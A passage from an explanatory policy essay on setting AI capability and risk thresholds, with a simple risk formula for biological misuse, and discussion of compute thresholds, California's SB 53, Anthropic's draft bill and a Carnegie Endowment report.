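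For AI, developers or regulators would first agree on a limit on the risk of a given harm. They would then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk exceeds the limit. They would use the same risk model to work out how strong the safeguards must be.

A simple version for biological weapons is

R = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − s),

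where R is the added risk of a successful attack per year, N is the number of people who would try, p₀ is each person's chance of success without the AI model, p₁ is their chance with it, and s is the share of the extra successes that safeguards prevent. The formula is accurate enough when the chances are small.

Suppose society accepts an added risk of 0.1% a year, and 50 people a year would try, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI help. Without safeguards, an AI model reaches the limit when it raises that chance to 3 in 100,000, so the capability threshold is a threefold increase. A stronger model that raises the chance to 21 in 100,000 adds a risk of 1% a year, so its safeguards must prevent 90% of the extra successes. If only five people a year would try, the same model adds a risk of 0.1% and needs no safeguards.

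Nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten, so this calculation is not yet a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. Two experts who want different thresholds can still use it to find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, how much the model would help them, or how much risk society should accept.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would help companies spend safety money consistently and make it harder to decide how much risk is acceptable after seeing the results. They also warn that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates of risk. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and they consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. Weighing an AI model's benefits against its possible harms is also necessary, and is a political judgement.

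Anthropic's draft bill sets only part of a risk threshold. It gives exact figures for the severity of harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "imminent". A court could read those words as requiring a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and that difference would matter more than whether the bill sets the figure at 50 deaths or 100.

### Did compute thresholds crowd out capability standards?

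In the 2026 debate over compute thresholds, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam argued that laws based on FLOP had displaced work on capability standards. Yo Shavit, another AI researcher, defended thresholds because they spare small developers.

The laws give Achiam's argument some support. SB 53 specifies its compute threshold exactly but sets no standards for the capability thresholds that large developers must describe, and Anthropic's draft bill would have prevented the Commerce Department from setting any. It is harder to show that compute thresholds caused this neglect. Capability standards are difficult to write, and the leading companies kept revising their own throughout the same period. Legislators might have written equally vague standards even if nobody had proposed counting FLOP.

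Transformer argued in 2024 that if a law dropped compute thresholds and required thorough capability tests of every new model, only the largest companies could afford to comply. This is a strong argument for having some cheap screen, but it doesn't show that compute alone is the best screen, since a revenue test protects small firms more directly.

The two positions are compatible, because a law can use compute to choose which models to test and still set serious standards for the tests. Achiam's complaint applies to laws that use compute this way but leave the testing standards to developers.

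The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others focuses on what happens after a company is covered by SB 53. It describes the law as a "trust but verify" system in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. It recommends that California seek fuller incident reports, strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also says that several decisions will shape the system for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

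Automated research is the hardest of these problems for a two-stage design. A model can speed up its developer's research before release, so the tests would have to begin when staff first use it.
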